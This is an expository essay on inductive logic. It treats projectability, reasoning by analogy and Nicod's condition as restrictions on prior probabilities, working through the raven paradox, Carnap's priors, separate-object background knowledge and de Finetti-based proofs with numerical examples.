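# Projectability and Reasoning by Analogy as Rules of Induction: Formal Statements, Background Knowledge and Nicod's Condition

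## The question and the ideas it needs

Projectability and reasoning by analogy are two rules of inductive reasoning, which goes from what one has observed to what one has not. Both concern single cases. Suppose that a birdwatcher sees a black raven. She may now expect the next raven to be black too. This is reasoning by analogy, because the two birds share one property, being a raven, and she expects them to share another. By projectability, she may note only that she has seen a black thing and become a little more confident that some other object, of any kind, is black. She may also count the bird as evidence for a law, "all ravens are black". The rule for this step is Nicod's condition, named after the French philosopher Jean Nicod.

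Analogy and projectability yield a prediction about one object, while Nicod's condition yields support for a generalisation, such as one about all ravens. In ordinary life, someone who accepts one of these inferences will usually accept the others, but Afshar and Sunehag (2013), in *On Nicod's Condition, Rules of Induction and the Raven Paradox*, proved that with certain background knowledge projectability and Nicod's condition lead to opposite conclusions about the same observation. They suspect that Nicod's condition seems obvious only because people confuse it with reasoning by analogy. Their formal versions of analogy and projectability extend those in Patrick Maher's *Probability Captures the Logic of Scientific Confirmation* (2004). The question is whether these two rules are sounder than Nicod's condition, and under what conditions people should rely on them.

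### Probability, confirmation and background knowledge

The conditional probability of A given B, written pr(A | B), is the probability of A on the supposition that B is true. It equals the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B. For example, a bag holds ten objects, including four stuffed ravens, three of which are black. If someone draws one object at random, the probability that it is a raven is 4/10 and the probability that it is a black raven is 3/10, so the probability that it is black given that it is a raven is (3/10)/(4/10) = 3/4.

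The prior is the probability function that a reasoner holds before any observation. If she learns B and nothing else, she adopts the prior's probabilities conditional on B. The prior therefore fixes in advance what she will conclude from any evidence she might meet, as Neth (2026) points out in *Gruesome predictions*. Neth treats these probabilities as the degrees of belief of a rational person. Maher disagrees in the encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory*. He argues that someone who is challenged for saying that a theory is probable on the evidence has to cite the evidence, and cannot answer by reporting how strongly they believe the theory. The mathematics is the same on either view, but the dispute affects what could count as a reason for or against a rule.

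"Confirms" has two senses. Evidence may raise the probability of a hypothesis, or it may make the hypothesis probable, which means putting its probability above some threshold of at least one half. Maher gives an example of the first without the second. If a fair coin lands heads on the first of 1,000 tosses, the probability that all 1,000 will land heads doubles but remains tiny. Conversely, evidence that lowers a probability from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves the hypothesis probable. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) distinguishes incremental from overall support in the same way. Here "confirms" always means "raises the probability of". A single black raven could hardly make it probable that all ravens are black, so no one would defend Nicod's condition in the other sense.

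Carl Hempel, the philosopher who made Nicod's remark famous, did not distinguish these senses of "confirm". He held that the hypotheses confirmed by a piece of evidence must be consistent with one another. This is true if confirming a hypothesis means making it probable, since two incompatible hypotheses cannot both have a probability above one half, but it is false if confirming means raising the probability. Before two tosses of a fair coin, "heads then tails" and "heads then heads" each have probability 1/4. If the first toss lands heads, each probability rises to 1/2, so the evidence confirms both hypotheses even though they cannot both be true.

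Whether evidence confirms a hypothesis also depends on background knowledge, which is what the reasoner knows before getting the evidence. In another of Maher's examples, a coin lands heads. This confirms that the coin has heads on both sides if one already knows that its two sides are alike, but not if one knows that the coin is normal. A full claim of confirmation therefore includes the background knowledge. Evidence E confirms hypothesis H given background knowledge D when pr(H | E.D) is greater than pr(H | D), where the dot means "and".

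A complete description of an object specifies whether it has each of the two properties in question. For ravens and blackness, there are four complete descriptions: black raven, non-black raven, black non-raven and non-black non-raven. A world with two objects can therefore be completely described in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, and a world with N objects in 4^N ways. A prior divides a total probability of 1 among these possible worlds, and the probability of any other statement is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

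A prior is exchangeable if its probabilities stay the same when the names of the objects are swapped. For example, "object 1 is a black raven and object 2 is not a raven" is then as probable as "object 2 is a black raven and object 1 is not a raven". Someone who is certain that the first of two emeralds is green and the second is blue does not have an exchangeable prior. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap treated exchangeability as a basic principle in his mathematical theory of induction. He argued in *On Inductive Logic* that inductive logic should treat all individuals on a par, and thought that earlier writers on probability had assumed this without saying so.

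### From Nicod's remark to the raven paradox

Nicod wrote in a 1924 book that, for a law of the form "A entails B", the presence of B in a case of A is favourable and its absence is unfavourable. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, made this into a criterion and added that objects that are not A are irrelevant to the law. He named the criterion after Nicod for convenience, without implying that Nicod was the first to hold the idea, and called it perhaps the most common tacit interpretation of confirmation. Philosophers now use "Nicod's condition" to mean only the part about favourable cases.

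Hempel noticed that the full criterion makes confirmation depend on wording. A black raven confirms "all ravens are black" but is irrelevant to "whatever is not black is not a raven", although the two sentences have the same content. This seemed to him absurd. Scientists who use a law to make a prediction feel free to put it in whichever equivalent form is convenient, and it would be odd if the prediction were sound with one form and unsound with the other. So he required that whatever confirms a sentence also confirm every logically equivalent sentence. Together with Nicod's condition, that requirement leads to the raven paradox:

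1. By Nicod's condition, an object that is neither black nor a raven confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven".
2. This sentence is logically equivalent to "all ravens are black", since each excludes non-black ravens and nothing else.
3. A green apple is neither black nor a raven.
4. Therefore a green apple confirms that all ravens are black.

Hempel's own examples were a red pencil, a green leaf and a yellow cow; the apple is a later example. The philosopher Nelson Goodman joked about the prospects for "indoor ornithology", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) quotes. Hempel accepted the conclusion. According to Afshar and Sunehag, so do most contemporary writers who work with probabilities, but they add that the apple gives the law only minute support because there are so many more non-black things than ravens. The philosopher Peter Vranas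 has argued that this addition also assumes a prior under which learning that an object is not black does not change the probability of the law. The alternative to accepting the conclusion is to give up Nicod's condition.

Reasoning by analogy does not lead to the paradox in this way, because it has no counterpart to step 2. The law about ravens and the law about non-black things are the same law in different words, but the probability that an object is black given that it is a raven is a different quantity from the probability that it is not a raven given that it is not black. In a collection of one black raven, one white raven, 49 other black things and 49 other non-black things, half of the ravens are black, while 49 of the 50 non-black things are not ravens. So even if observing a green apple makes it more likely that the next non-black object will not be a raven, nothing follows by logic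 alone about the colour of the next raven.

Carnap, writing in the same year as Hempel, called the inference from one sample to another "the most important inductive inference" and thought that philosophers had overestimated the role of universal laws. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, will bet that the next swan is white but refuse to bet that every swan in the universe is. He does not need the universal law to make his prediction. Similarly, an engineer who calls a law of mechanics very reliable means that his bridge will not be an exception to it, not that it has no exceptions anywhere in space and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* traces versions of this view to both John Stuart Mill and Carnap. On this view, the basic form of induction runs from particular cases to another particular case and does not need a generalisation in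 between.

The word "projectable" goes back to Goodman, who spelled it "projectible". In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) he asked which predicates people can rightly project from examined cases to unexamined ones, and he invented the predicate "grue" to show that not every predicate can rightly be projected this way.

### Why a rule of induction is a restriction on priors

An agent's prior determines in advance how the agent will respond to evidence, so a rule about how evidence ought to count is in effect a rule about which priors are acceptable. Afshar and Sunehag describe rules of induction this way, as restrictions on the class of probability functions or, equivalently, on the class of rational agents.

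Neth's example of two emeralds illustrates the restriction. Each emerald is either green (G) or blue (B), so there are four possible sequences. The table gives three priors over these sequences, each of which assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second emerald being green.

| Prior | GG | GB | BG | BB | Second is green, after a green first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences equally probable | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
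| All three totals of green equally probable | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Mixed pairs favoured | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Someone with the middle prior learns from experience, since one green emerald makes another more likely. With the bottom prior, one green emerald makes another less likely. Neth observes that this prior would suit someone who is drawing both stones from an urn and is two-thirds confident that it holds one of each colour. In general, a green first emerald raises the probability of a green second one exactly when the probability of GG times that of BB exceeds the probability of GB times that of BG. In this two-emerald world, the strong form of Projectability for green is equivalent to that inequality, so it excludes the top and bottom priors. A weaker form forbids only a fall in probability, so it allows the top prior. All three priors are exchangeable, so exchangeability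 alone does not guarantee learning from experience in the two-emerald case.

The top row is the uniform prior, which gives every complete description of the world the same probability. It treats the colours of the stones as independent tosses of a fair coin, so observing some stones doesn't change the probabilities for the rest, although it looks like the natural choice for someone who knows nothing. The probability of a second green emerald after a first is 1/4 divided by 1/2, which is 1/2, the same as before. After 99 green emeralds out of a hundred, the probability that the last is green is still 1/2. Neth credits the mathematician George Boole with noticing this first, in 1854. Carnap derived the same result for 101 objects and one property. There are 2 to the power 101 possible worlds, all equally probable, and exactly two of them fit any given report on the first hundred objects. The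 last object has the property in only one of these two, so the answer is 1/2 whether 100, 50 or none of the first hundred have it. Carnap wrote that to adopt this prior is to resolve "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein's definition of probability in the *Tractatus* had the same consequence.

This failure matters for Hempel's later defence of Nicod's condition. Critics had described situations in which a black raven would count against the law that all ravens are black, and Hempel replied that one should judge the condition with no background information at all. Afshar and Sunehag answer that background knowledge and priors are convertible. Instead of telling a reasoner that some object is a raven, a critic can give her a prior on which it is almost certainly a raven, with nearly the same effect. Perfect ignorance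 would therefore require an unbiased prior as well as no observations. If the unbiased prior is the uniform one, they conclude, induction from perfect ignorance is impossible. This conclusion depends heavily on that assumption, because the middle prior in the table also has some claim to express ignorance, about how many of the emeralds are green, and a reasoner who holds it does learn. The argument does establish that Hempel cannot avoid choosing a prior by excluding background information, and that the uniform prior, the most obvious candidate for neutrality, is useless for prediction.

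Under the uniform prior, evidence can also make a generalisation more probable without changing predictions about unseen objects. In the two-emerald world, the probability that all emeralds are green rises from 1/4 to 1/2 after a green first emerald, because one of the two possible exceptions has been ruled out. The probability that the other emerald is green stays at 1/2. Afshar and Sunehag point out that, for the same reason, the uniform prior satisfies Nicod's condition when the background consists of complete descriptions of some objects, since each black raven removes a possible counterexample. So someone can satisfy Nicod's condition without ever learning anything about objects they have not seen.

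Conversely, instances can support predictions without confirming the law. Under the probability function that Carnap favoured, a law such as "all swans are white" has probability zero in an infinite universe, however many white swans have been observed. Yet the probability that the next swan is white approaches 1 as observations of white swans accumulate without exception.

### What could count for or against a rule

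A rule of induction restricts priors, so a prior that violates the rule is not enough to refute it. Any such rule has some prior that violates it, and a defender can always reply that the prior is at fault. This problem arises in practice with Nicod's condition. Maher found in 1999 that the condition held for one of Carnap's probability functions, and in 2004 that it could fail for a more complex function. Afshar and Sunehag therefore propose a broader test, on which a rule is plausible if it holds for a large class of realistic background knowledge and a large class of reasonable priors. A reasonable prior must, among other things, obey rules that are more directly intuitive. An obvious weakness of the test is that a philosopher who finds Nicod's condition more compelling than projectability could use that condition to decide which priors are reasonable, and then test projectability against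 them. Afshar and Sunehag admit that they cannot prove what is intuitive.

Several kinds of evidence can still bear on the matter. A proof can show that a rule follows from some condition on priors, such as exchangeability, or that two rules are incompatible, though it doesn't settle which of the two to keep. Calculated examples establish less, but a single prior can refute the claim that a rule holds for every prior of a given class, and the calculation also shows how large an effect is. In a thought experiment, we describe a situation in enough detail that most people agree on what the evidence supports, then compare their judgment with what the rule implies.

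Psychologists can observe how people generalise from one case to another, but philosophers disagree about how much weight such findings deserve. Hempel would have given them little. He argued that a feeling of conviction varies from person to person and is often deceptive, so it can be neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound inference, and that those who appeal to it confuse logic with psychology. Maher holds that the probability relevant to confirmation is a concept of ordinary language, which people learn from examples. Because competent speakers mostly apply such concepts correctly, he takes wide agreement on a probability judgement to be good reason to think it true. On that view, if a rule conflicted with what nearly everyone concludes from a black raven, that would be a reason to doubt the rule.

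## The rules written as inequalities, and the limit on background knowledge

Afshar and Sunehag state their rules for a world with a known, finite number N of named objects, where the only facts about an object are whether it has property F and whether it has property G. Two objects, a and b, are enough to show how the rules work, with F as "is a raven" and G as "is black".

A prior for this world can come from one of Carnap's formulas. Suppose that someone has examined n objects. The probability that the next one fits a given description is then

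(number of examined objects that fit + λ × initial probability of fitting) / (n + λ).

The constant λ measures resistance to generalisation, so the larger it is, the more slowly observation changes the initial probabilities. If λ is 4 and each of the four complete descriptions starts at 1/4, the formula becomes (n_i + 1)/(n + 4), where n_i is the number of examined objects with description i. So a is a black raven with probability 1/4. If a is a black raven, b is also one with probability (1 + 1)/(1 + 4) = 2/5, and has each of the other descriptions with probability 1/5. Two black ravens therefore have probability 1/4 × 2/5 = 0.10, while a black raven followed by a non-black one has probability 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.05. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other worlds.

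| | b is a black raven | b is a non-black raven | b is a black non-raven | b is a non-black non-raven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is a black raven | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a is a non-black raven | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| a is a black non-raven | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| a is a non-black non-raven | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

### Projectability

Let ψ stand for a property, such as F or G, and write ψa for "a has ψ". D is the background knowledge.

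- Strong projectability: pr(ψb | ψa.D) > pr(ψb | D)
- Weak projectability: pr(ψb | ψa.D) ≥ pr(ψb | D)

The inequality must hold for all objects a and b, and for every D of a permitted kind that does not already settle whether a has ψ or whether b has ψ. If D settled whether a has ψ, the evidence would add nothing, and if D settled whether b has ψ, no evidence could change the answer. Afshar and Sunehag mean the weak form when they write "projectability" without qualification.

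In the example, b is black with probability 0.5. The worlds in which a is black have a total probability of 0.5, and those in which both are black total 0.3. Learning that a is black therefore raises the probability that b is black to 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

Afshar and Sunehag justify the rule by the uniformity of nature, the principle that uniformity is more probable in advance than diversity. One more object with ψ increases the share of observed objects that have it. If samples tend to resemble the populations they come from, the estimated share in the whole population should also rise. This argument explains why the rule is appealing but hardly proves it, because assuming that samples tend to resemble populations already assumes something about which priors are reasonable.

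The difference between the two forms matters as soon as the reasoner knows something. Suppose she knows that b is a raven and a is not, and then learns that a is black. In the table, the probability that b is black is 0.5 both before and after, which weak projectability allows but strong projectability rules out. Maher, in *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation*, thinks the probability ought to rise a little because, for all we know at the start, being a raven may have nothing to do with being black, in which case any black object is some evidence that another will be black. His own probability functions produce this rise, but *Confirmation Theory* reports that none of the functions in Carnap's original family does. Requiring strong projectability with this background therefore means rejecting the whole family, including the prior in the table.

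### Reasoning by analogy

Write FGa for "a is both F and G".

- Reasoning by analogy: pr(Gb | Fb.FGa.D) > pr(Gb | Fb.D)

On both sides of the inequality, the reasoner knows that b is a raven, and on the left she has also learned that a is a black raven. In the example, the probability that b is black is 0.5 if she knows only that b is a raven. Once she learns about a, only two worlds remain, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.05, and b is black in the more probable one. The probability that b is black therefore rises to 0.10/0.15, or about 0.667.

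Carnap's definition, which Mary Hesse quotes in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, covers the case in which two individuals agree in certain properties and one of them has a further property. He compared the resulting probability that the other has it too with the probability of this on no evidence. This comparison can overstate the effect of the analogy. If a prior already favours black ravens over ravens of other colours, learning that b is a raven makes b more likely to be black even without any evidence about a. Maher, and later Afshar and Sunehag, avoid this by assuming from the start that b is a raven.

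Even so, their inequality does not guarantee that the similarity between a and b makes any difference. Suppose that a reasoner thinks colour has nothing to do with species, but expects black things to be common once she has seen one. She satisfies the inequality, because learning that a is a black raven raises her probability that b is black, but learning that a is a black shoe would raise it just as much. *Confirmation Theory* contains a condition that isolates the effect of the similarity, in which the reasoner already knows that a is black and the evidence is that a and b are both ravens. In the example, this evidence raises the probability that b is black from 0.6 to 0.667, but it changes nothing for the reasoner who thinks colour and species are unrelated. So of the total rise in the example from 0.5 to 0.667, the increase to 0.6 comes from learning that a is black, and the rest from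 learning that a and b are both ravens.

Afshar and Sunehag's proviso for this rule is that D must not settle Fa, Ga or Gb. This is slightly too weak in one place and too strong in another, though correcting it doesn't change the idea of the rule. Suppose D is "b is not a non-black raven". This leaves b's colour open, but together with the fact that b is a raven it entails that b is black. Both sides of the inequality then equal 1, so the strict inequality fails for every prior. The proviso should therefore require that D and Fb together leave Gb open. The requirement that D leave Fa open can be dropped. Afshar and Sunehag drop it themselves in a later proof, where they apply the rule to objects that the reasoner already knows to be ravens. In the example, if the reasoner already knows that both objects are ravens, learning that a is black still raises the probability that b is black from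 0.5 to 0.667.

A more serious limitation is that the formal world has only two properties. Maher notes that people who reason by analogy usually know some ways in which the two things differ as well as some in which they are alike. A birdwatcher may know that one raven is old and the other young. Representing a known difference as well as a shared property and a predicted one requires a third property.

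### Nicod's condition

Let H be the law that every F is G, taken as a claim about all N objects.

- Nicod's condition: pr(H | FGa.D) > pr(H | D)

Here D must not settle whether a is both F and G, or whether H is true. As with the other rules, the evidence must be consistent with D, and its probability given D must lie strictly between 0 and 1.

In the example, H is true in the nine worlds without a non-black raven, which have a total probability of 0.6. Given that a is a black raven, H fails only if b is a non-black raven, which has probability 1/5, so the probability of H rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

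The size of this rise depends on what the reasoner already knew about a. If she knew that a was a raven, the probability of H was 0.4, because there was an even chance that a was an exception, and learning that a is black doubles it to 0.8. If she knew only that a was not a non-black raven, the probability of H was already 0.8, and learning that a is a black raven does not change it, so Nicod's condition fails for this background. Maher proves in *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation* that the increase when a is known to be a raven does not depend on Carnap's formula. If a is a raven, the law entails that a is black, and verifying a consequence of a hypothesis raises the hypothesis's probability, provided that neither the hypothesis nor the consequence was already certain or impossible.

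All these statements assume that the reasoner knows how many objects there are. Afshar and Sunehag relax this by allowing the size of the world, meaning the number of objects in it, to vary between known limits. The probability of the law is then the average of its probabilities at each size, weighted by how probable that size is. If seeing a black raven raises the law's probability at every size without changing the weights, it raises the average. The condition on the weights is necessary because if seeing the raven also made a much larger world more likely, and the law were less probable in larger worlds, the average could fall even though the law had become more probable at each size.

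### What Afshar and Sunehag changed in Maher's rules

Maher's definition of confirmation includes background knowledge, but his versions of projectability and analogy allow almost none. In *Probability captures the logic of scientific confirmation*, the background for what he calls absolute projectability is a logical truth, which amounts to knowing nothing. For analogy, it is only the fact that b is F. For Nicod's condition, he does not fix the background, and he shows that whether the condition holds depends on it. Afshar and Sunehag add background knowledge D to the first two rules and let it vary. They also add the weak form of projectability, since Maher defined only the strong one.

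Adding D makes the rules much more demanding. Without D, projectability applies only to the first observation. With D, the reasoner can move each observation into the background and apply the rule again to the next. If the example is extended to more objects, the probability that the next one is black rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after one black object, 0.667 after two and 0.714 after three. Afshar and Sunehag's proofs depend on this repetition, because the probability that a whole group of objects is black is the product of the probabilities that each object is black given that the earlier ones are.

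Afshar and Sunehag also use the rules differently from Maher. Maher first specifies a class of probability functions, then proves that every function in it makes the basic properties projectable and supports simple analogies. He counts this agreement with ordinary judgement as evidence that his functions are good. Afshar and Sunehag start with the inequalities and judge a prior by whether it satisfies them.

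### Background knowledge that defeats any rule

If D can be any proposition, every prior fails. Afshar and Sunehag give two examples. The one against projectability uses the background "if object 1 is F, no other object is". Someone who then learns that object 1 is F can be certain that object 2 is not. The one against Nicod's condition uses "if object 1 is both F and G, then H is false", which Maher had used in a formal theorem. Observing that object 1 is a black raven then refutes the law that all ravens are black. They don't give an example against analogy, but "if a is a black raven, b is not black" is one. The table shows the effects of these conditionals, and of a milder piece of background knowledge, in the two-object world.

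| Background knowledge | Evidence | Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If a is a raven, b is not | a is a raven | b is a raven | 0.286 | 0 |
| b is a raven; if a is a black raven, b is not black | a is a black raven | b is black | 0.375 | 0 |
| If a is a black raven, not all ravens are black | a is a black raven | All ravens are black | 0.5 | 0 |
| At least one of a and b is a raven | a is a raven | b is a raven | 0.714 | 0.6 |

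The first three rows use the same construction, which works for any rule on which evidence E confirms hypothesis X. The background knowledge is "if E, then not X". X has a positive probability before E is learned, as long as it could be true without E, and a probability of zero afterwards, because E and the background together entail that X is false. The figures in the "before" column come from Carnap's formula, but the zeros would be the same for any prior. So no possible reasoner could satisfy a rule that had to hold for all background knowledge.

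The reasoner's predictions in these cases are correct. Afshar and Sunehag illustrate this with a camp of 100 captives in which the guards will execute ten at random. Each captive initially faces a risk of 10 in 100. When the guards choose someone else, the risk to each remaining captive falls slightly, to 9 in 99. A captive who followed projectability and became more afraid after each such choice would be making an arithmetic error. *Confirmation Theory* gives a similar case for Nicod's condition. If we know that any ravens that exist include at least one that is not black, then seeing a black raven proves that not all ravens are black.

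The situation in the last row of the table could easily happen, whereas conditionals like "if a is a black raven, b is not black" look like philosophers' inventions. Suppose a birdwatcher hears a raven croak in a bush that holds two birds, and so learns that at least one of them is a raven. Each bird is now a raven with probability 0.714. When she sees that a is a raven, the croak no longer gives her any extra reason to think that b is one, and b's probability drops to 0.6, the value it would have had if she had seen a without hearing the croak.

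### Separate-object background

In each of these cases, the background knowledge links one object's properties to another's, so Afshar and Sunehag allow only background knowledge without such links. They define a set Δ of consistent propositions, each a conjunction of statements about single objects. Each statement applies F, G, a complete description, or the negation of one of these to its object. They describe this as the kind of knowledge people can get directly by observing separate objects.

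In the table of 16 worlds, separate-object background deletes whole rows if it is about a and whole columns if it is about b. "a is a raven" deletes the two bottom rows. "a is not a non-black raven" deletes the second row, and is admissible even though it leaves three possibilities open, because all three are possibilities for a alone. "If a is a raven, b is not" deletes only the four worlds in the top left corner, where both are ravens, and keeps the rest of those rows and columns. Deleting whole rows and columns cannot produce this result, so the proposition is not in Δ.

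Some other cases are less obvious:

| In Δ | Not in Δ |
|---|---|
| a is black, and b is not a raven | Either a is black or b is not a raven |
| All ravens are black | Some raven is not black |
| Every object is a raven | Exactly k of the N objects are ravens (k strictly between 1 and N) |
| a and b are both black | a and b are the same colour |

The law "all ravens are black" is in Δ because it puts the same condition on each object separately, that it is not a non-black raven. Its denial is not in Δ. It implies that there is an exception without identifying it, so finding that one object is not the exception makes it more likely that each of the others is. Fixing the number of ravens at exactly k has the same effect, because each raven found leaves fewer among the remaining objects, as with the captives. Afshar and Sunehag exclude such counts for k strictly between 1 and N, but their reasoning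 also applies to k = 1, since "exactly one object is a raven" doesn't identify the raven.

The last row shows that the restriction also excludes knowledge that would help induction. Someone who knows that a and b are either both black or both not black can raise her probability that b is black from 0.5 to 1 as soon as she sees that a is black. Ordinary generalisation often relies on such knowledge. For example, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample expects the same result from the next because she already believes that samples of one substance melt at the same temperature.

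The croak in the bush also shows that direct observation can yield a link, so Afshar and Sunehag's definition of Δ does not quite separate what people observe from what they infer or hear from others. It does not need to, because it only limits the scope of their claim. In a footnote they deny that background outside Δ is implausible and say only that they are not investigating it. An advantage of the definition is that anyone can check whether a proposition is in Δ without first deciding whether induction works with that proposition as background.

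Hempel's restriction was much stricter, since he allowed no background information. Replying in 1967 to the statistician I. J. Good, he wrote that a counterexample to Nicod's condition would have to show that a black crow can fail to support the law about crows when we consider it by itself, "without reference to any other information". This protects the condition from linking facts but makes it useless to anyone with background knowledge. Afshar and Sunehag's restriction lets the reasoner use everything she has learned by examining objects one at a time.

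### How excluded facts return through the prior

Neither boundary keeps a linking fact out altogether, because background knowledge and priors are convertible. The reason is that a reasoner learns by conditioning her prior on what she discovers, which is also how *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* models learning. Let pr be one person's prior, and let a second person have the prior pr*, where pr*(X) = pr(X | D) for every statement X. Then for any evidence E,

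pr*(X | E) = pr(X | E.D).

The second person has no background knowledge, yet she responds to every piece of evidence exactly as the first person does after learning D.

Afshar and Sunehag do not allow this exact copy, because it gives probability zero to every world that D excludes. They adopt Cournot's principle, on which nothing that might or might not happen has a prior probability of 0 or 1. If a reasoner were certain beforehand that a is a raven and it turned out not to be, her conditional probabilities would be undefined. Afshar and Sunehag therefore use near-certainty, which can come as close to the exact copy as one likes. They read Good's answer to Hempel as replacing the background information with the initial beliefs of a newborn baby.

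The same thing can happen with projectability. Suppose the reasoner gives "if a is a raven, b is not" a prior probability of 0.99 instead of having it as background knowledge. Within the worlds where it is true, and within those where it is false, she keeps the proportions from Carnap's formula. All 16 worlds are still possible, and her background knowledge is empty, which Δ allows. Learning that a is a raven lowers her probability that b is a raven from 0.293 to 0.034, so she violates even weak projectability without any linking background.

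Neth's prior that favours mixed pairs of emeralds is a milder case of the same thing. The restriction excludes "exactly one is green" from the background knowledge, but a reasoner can still suspect that exactly one is green.

Exchangeability does not solve the problem, because a reasoner with an exchangeable prior can still be nearly certain that a and b are not both ravens, or of any statement about how many ravens there are. Such statements treat a and b alike. Exchangeability does exclude a prior on which a is almost certainly a raven and b is not, since that prior treats them differently. So it rules out some facts about single objects that would have been harmless as background knowledge, but allows harmful facts that link objects.

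Convertibility also allows a reasoner to use helpful links that are not in Δ. Afshar and Sunehag give the example of the belief that animals of the same kind often have similar colours. A language with only "raven" and "black" cannot express this belief, but a reasoner who holds it can still have a prior on which one black raven strongly suggests another. By their definition, anything we cannot express as a set of possible worlds belongs to the prior, not to background knowledge.

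The restriction matters mainly because it makes it possible for a prior to obey the rules, which no prior could do with unlimited background knowledge. In the two-object world, Carnap's prior satisfies weak projectability for ravens and for blackness, and satisfies analogy with the repaired proviso, for any separate-object background. The guarantee for projectability fails once there is a third object. The restriction also helps to locate the cause of a failure. If a prior violates projectability when the background contains no links between objects, the links must be in the prior, and we can ask whether a reasonable person would start with them. The restriction does not answer that question, so limiting background knowledge does little to defend projectability if any prior is still accepted.

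Afshar and Sunehag also report that they "did not find a pathological example" in Δ for projectability or analogy, meaning a case in which the rule conflicts with intuition. They do not say how they searched or whose intuitions they consulted. Because this claim concerns intuition, showing that some prior breaks a rule inside Δ would not refute it unless following the prior also seemed more sensible than following the rule. The most promising places to look for a pathological example are backgrounds that describe some objects only in part, because there the evidence can bear on b indirectly, by changing what the reasoner expects of a third object.

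They do not claim that Nicod's condition always holds, even when the background knowledge is in Δ. They cite an existing objection in which the background is simply "a is not a raven", which is plainly in Δ. By Nicod's condition, applied to the law in the form "whatever is not black is not a raven", discovering that a is neither black nor a raven should confirm the law. But someone who already knows that a is not a raven knows that it cannot be an exception, and it is hard to see why she should learn anything more about ravens from its colour. In the two-object example, the law has a probability of 0.8 both before and after she learns the colour.

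## Proofs from symmetry: when projectability and analogy follow, and when they fail

Limiting background knowledge to facts about separate objects does not determine which priors obey the rules. Exchangeable priors are the natural candidates, since someone who treats all objects alike would seem to have no reason to exempt the next object from what she has learned about earlier ones. Exchangeability implies projectability, given two provisos, but only part of the rule of analogy.

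### De Finetti's theorem and weak projectability

The proof for projectability starts from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. He proved that if a reasoner has an exchangeable prior over an infinite sequence of objects and considers only one property, ψ, her probabilities match those of someone who thinks that each object has ψ with the same unknown chance θ, independently of the others. The usual example is a coin of unknown bias θ. The probability of a particular sequence of n tosses with h heads is an average of θ^h × (1 − θ)^(n − h) over all possible biases, weighted by a prior over biases (Huttegger, 2016, *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*). The reasoner does not have to believe in chances, since the theorem concerns only the form of her probabilities.

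Write E[θ] for the average of θ under her weights. Then a has ψ with probability E[θ]. For any fixed θ the two objects are independent, so both have ψ with probability E[θ²]. Therefore

pr(ψb | ψa) = E[θ²] / E[θ].

The variance of θ, E[θ²] − E[θ]², is an average of squared distances from the mean, so it cannot be negative, and E[θ²] is at least E[θ]². Dividing both sides by E[θ] shows that pr(ψb | ψa) is at least E[θ], which is pr(ψb), and this is weak projectability. Finding that a has ψ makes high values of θ more probable and low values less probable, which makes it more probable that b has ψ.

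The three priors for two emeralds show how the effect of a green first emerald depends on the variance of θ. The prior that makes all totals of green equally probable corresponds to a θ equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Then E[θ] is 1/2 and E[θ²] is 1/3, so a green first emerald raises the probability of a green second one from 1/2 to 2/3. The uniform prior corresponds to certainty that θ is 1/2, so the variance is zero and the reasoner learns nothing about the second emerald from the first. The prior that favours mixed pairs gives two green emeralds a probability of 1/6, so it would need E[θ²] = 1/6 and E[θ]² = 1/4, a variance of −1/12. Since a variance cannot be negative, no infinite exchangeable sequence can begin with two emeralds that have this prior.

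Strong projectability therefore requires, in addition to exchangeability, that the reasoner is not already certain of θ. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this extra condition controversial. He argued that inductive logic cannot combine learning from instances with what he called Hume's principle, that all distinct events are logically independent. Groves (2015), in *Let's Reappraise Carnapian Inductive Logic!*, accepts that the two conflict, but agrees with the mathematician John Kemeny that an inductive logic need not include both. If we read Salmon's independence as probabilistic independence, the reasoner who accepts it is certain of θ, so she satisfies weak but not strong projectability.

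Carnap's school called the result the principle of instantial relevance. In *Reasoning by Analogy in Inductive Logic*, Hill (2013) credits Haim Gaifman with the first proof that it follows from exchangeability, and Jürgen Humburg with the short proof, which uses the fact that a square cannot be negative. Humburg's chapter, *The Principle of Instantial Relevance*, appeared with Gaifman's in a 1971 volume that Carnap co-edited. Hill sees the result as a further argument for exchangeability, since anyone who accepts exchangeability gets one of the main forms of inductive inference without further assumptions.

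The proof still works when the reasoner has background knowledge about other objects. Suppose she learns D, which does not mention a or b. She multiplies the weight of each value of θ by the probability of D at that value, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. For a fixed θ, a and b are still independent of each other and of D. The variance under the new weights cannot be negative either, so the same argument gives pr(ψb | ψa.D) ≥ pr(ψb | D). *Six Problems in Pure Inductive Logic* (Paris and Vencovská, 2018) states the principle in this general form. D may also link the other objects to each other, as "exactly one of c and d is a raven" does.

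### Populations that run out

De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence, but Afshar and Sunehag's world contains exactly N objects. Neth cites a 1977 result by Persi Diaconis that every finite exchangeable sequence is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose contents are uncertain. Finding an object with ψ is then evidence that the urn contained many such objects, but it also leaves one fewer of them inside.

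In the camp where guards will execute exactly 10 of 100 captives, only the second effect operates, because the captives already know the total. If they are unsure of the total, the first effect returns. Let K be the number of objects, out of N, that have ψ, and let p be the probability that any given object has it. Learning ψa leaves the probability of ψb the same or higher exactly when the variance of K is at least N × p × (1 − p), which is the variance K would have if each object had ψ independently with probability p. For the camp, this threshold is 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9. Where the table gives two possible totals, the captive thinks them equally likely.

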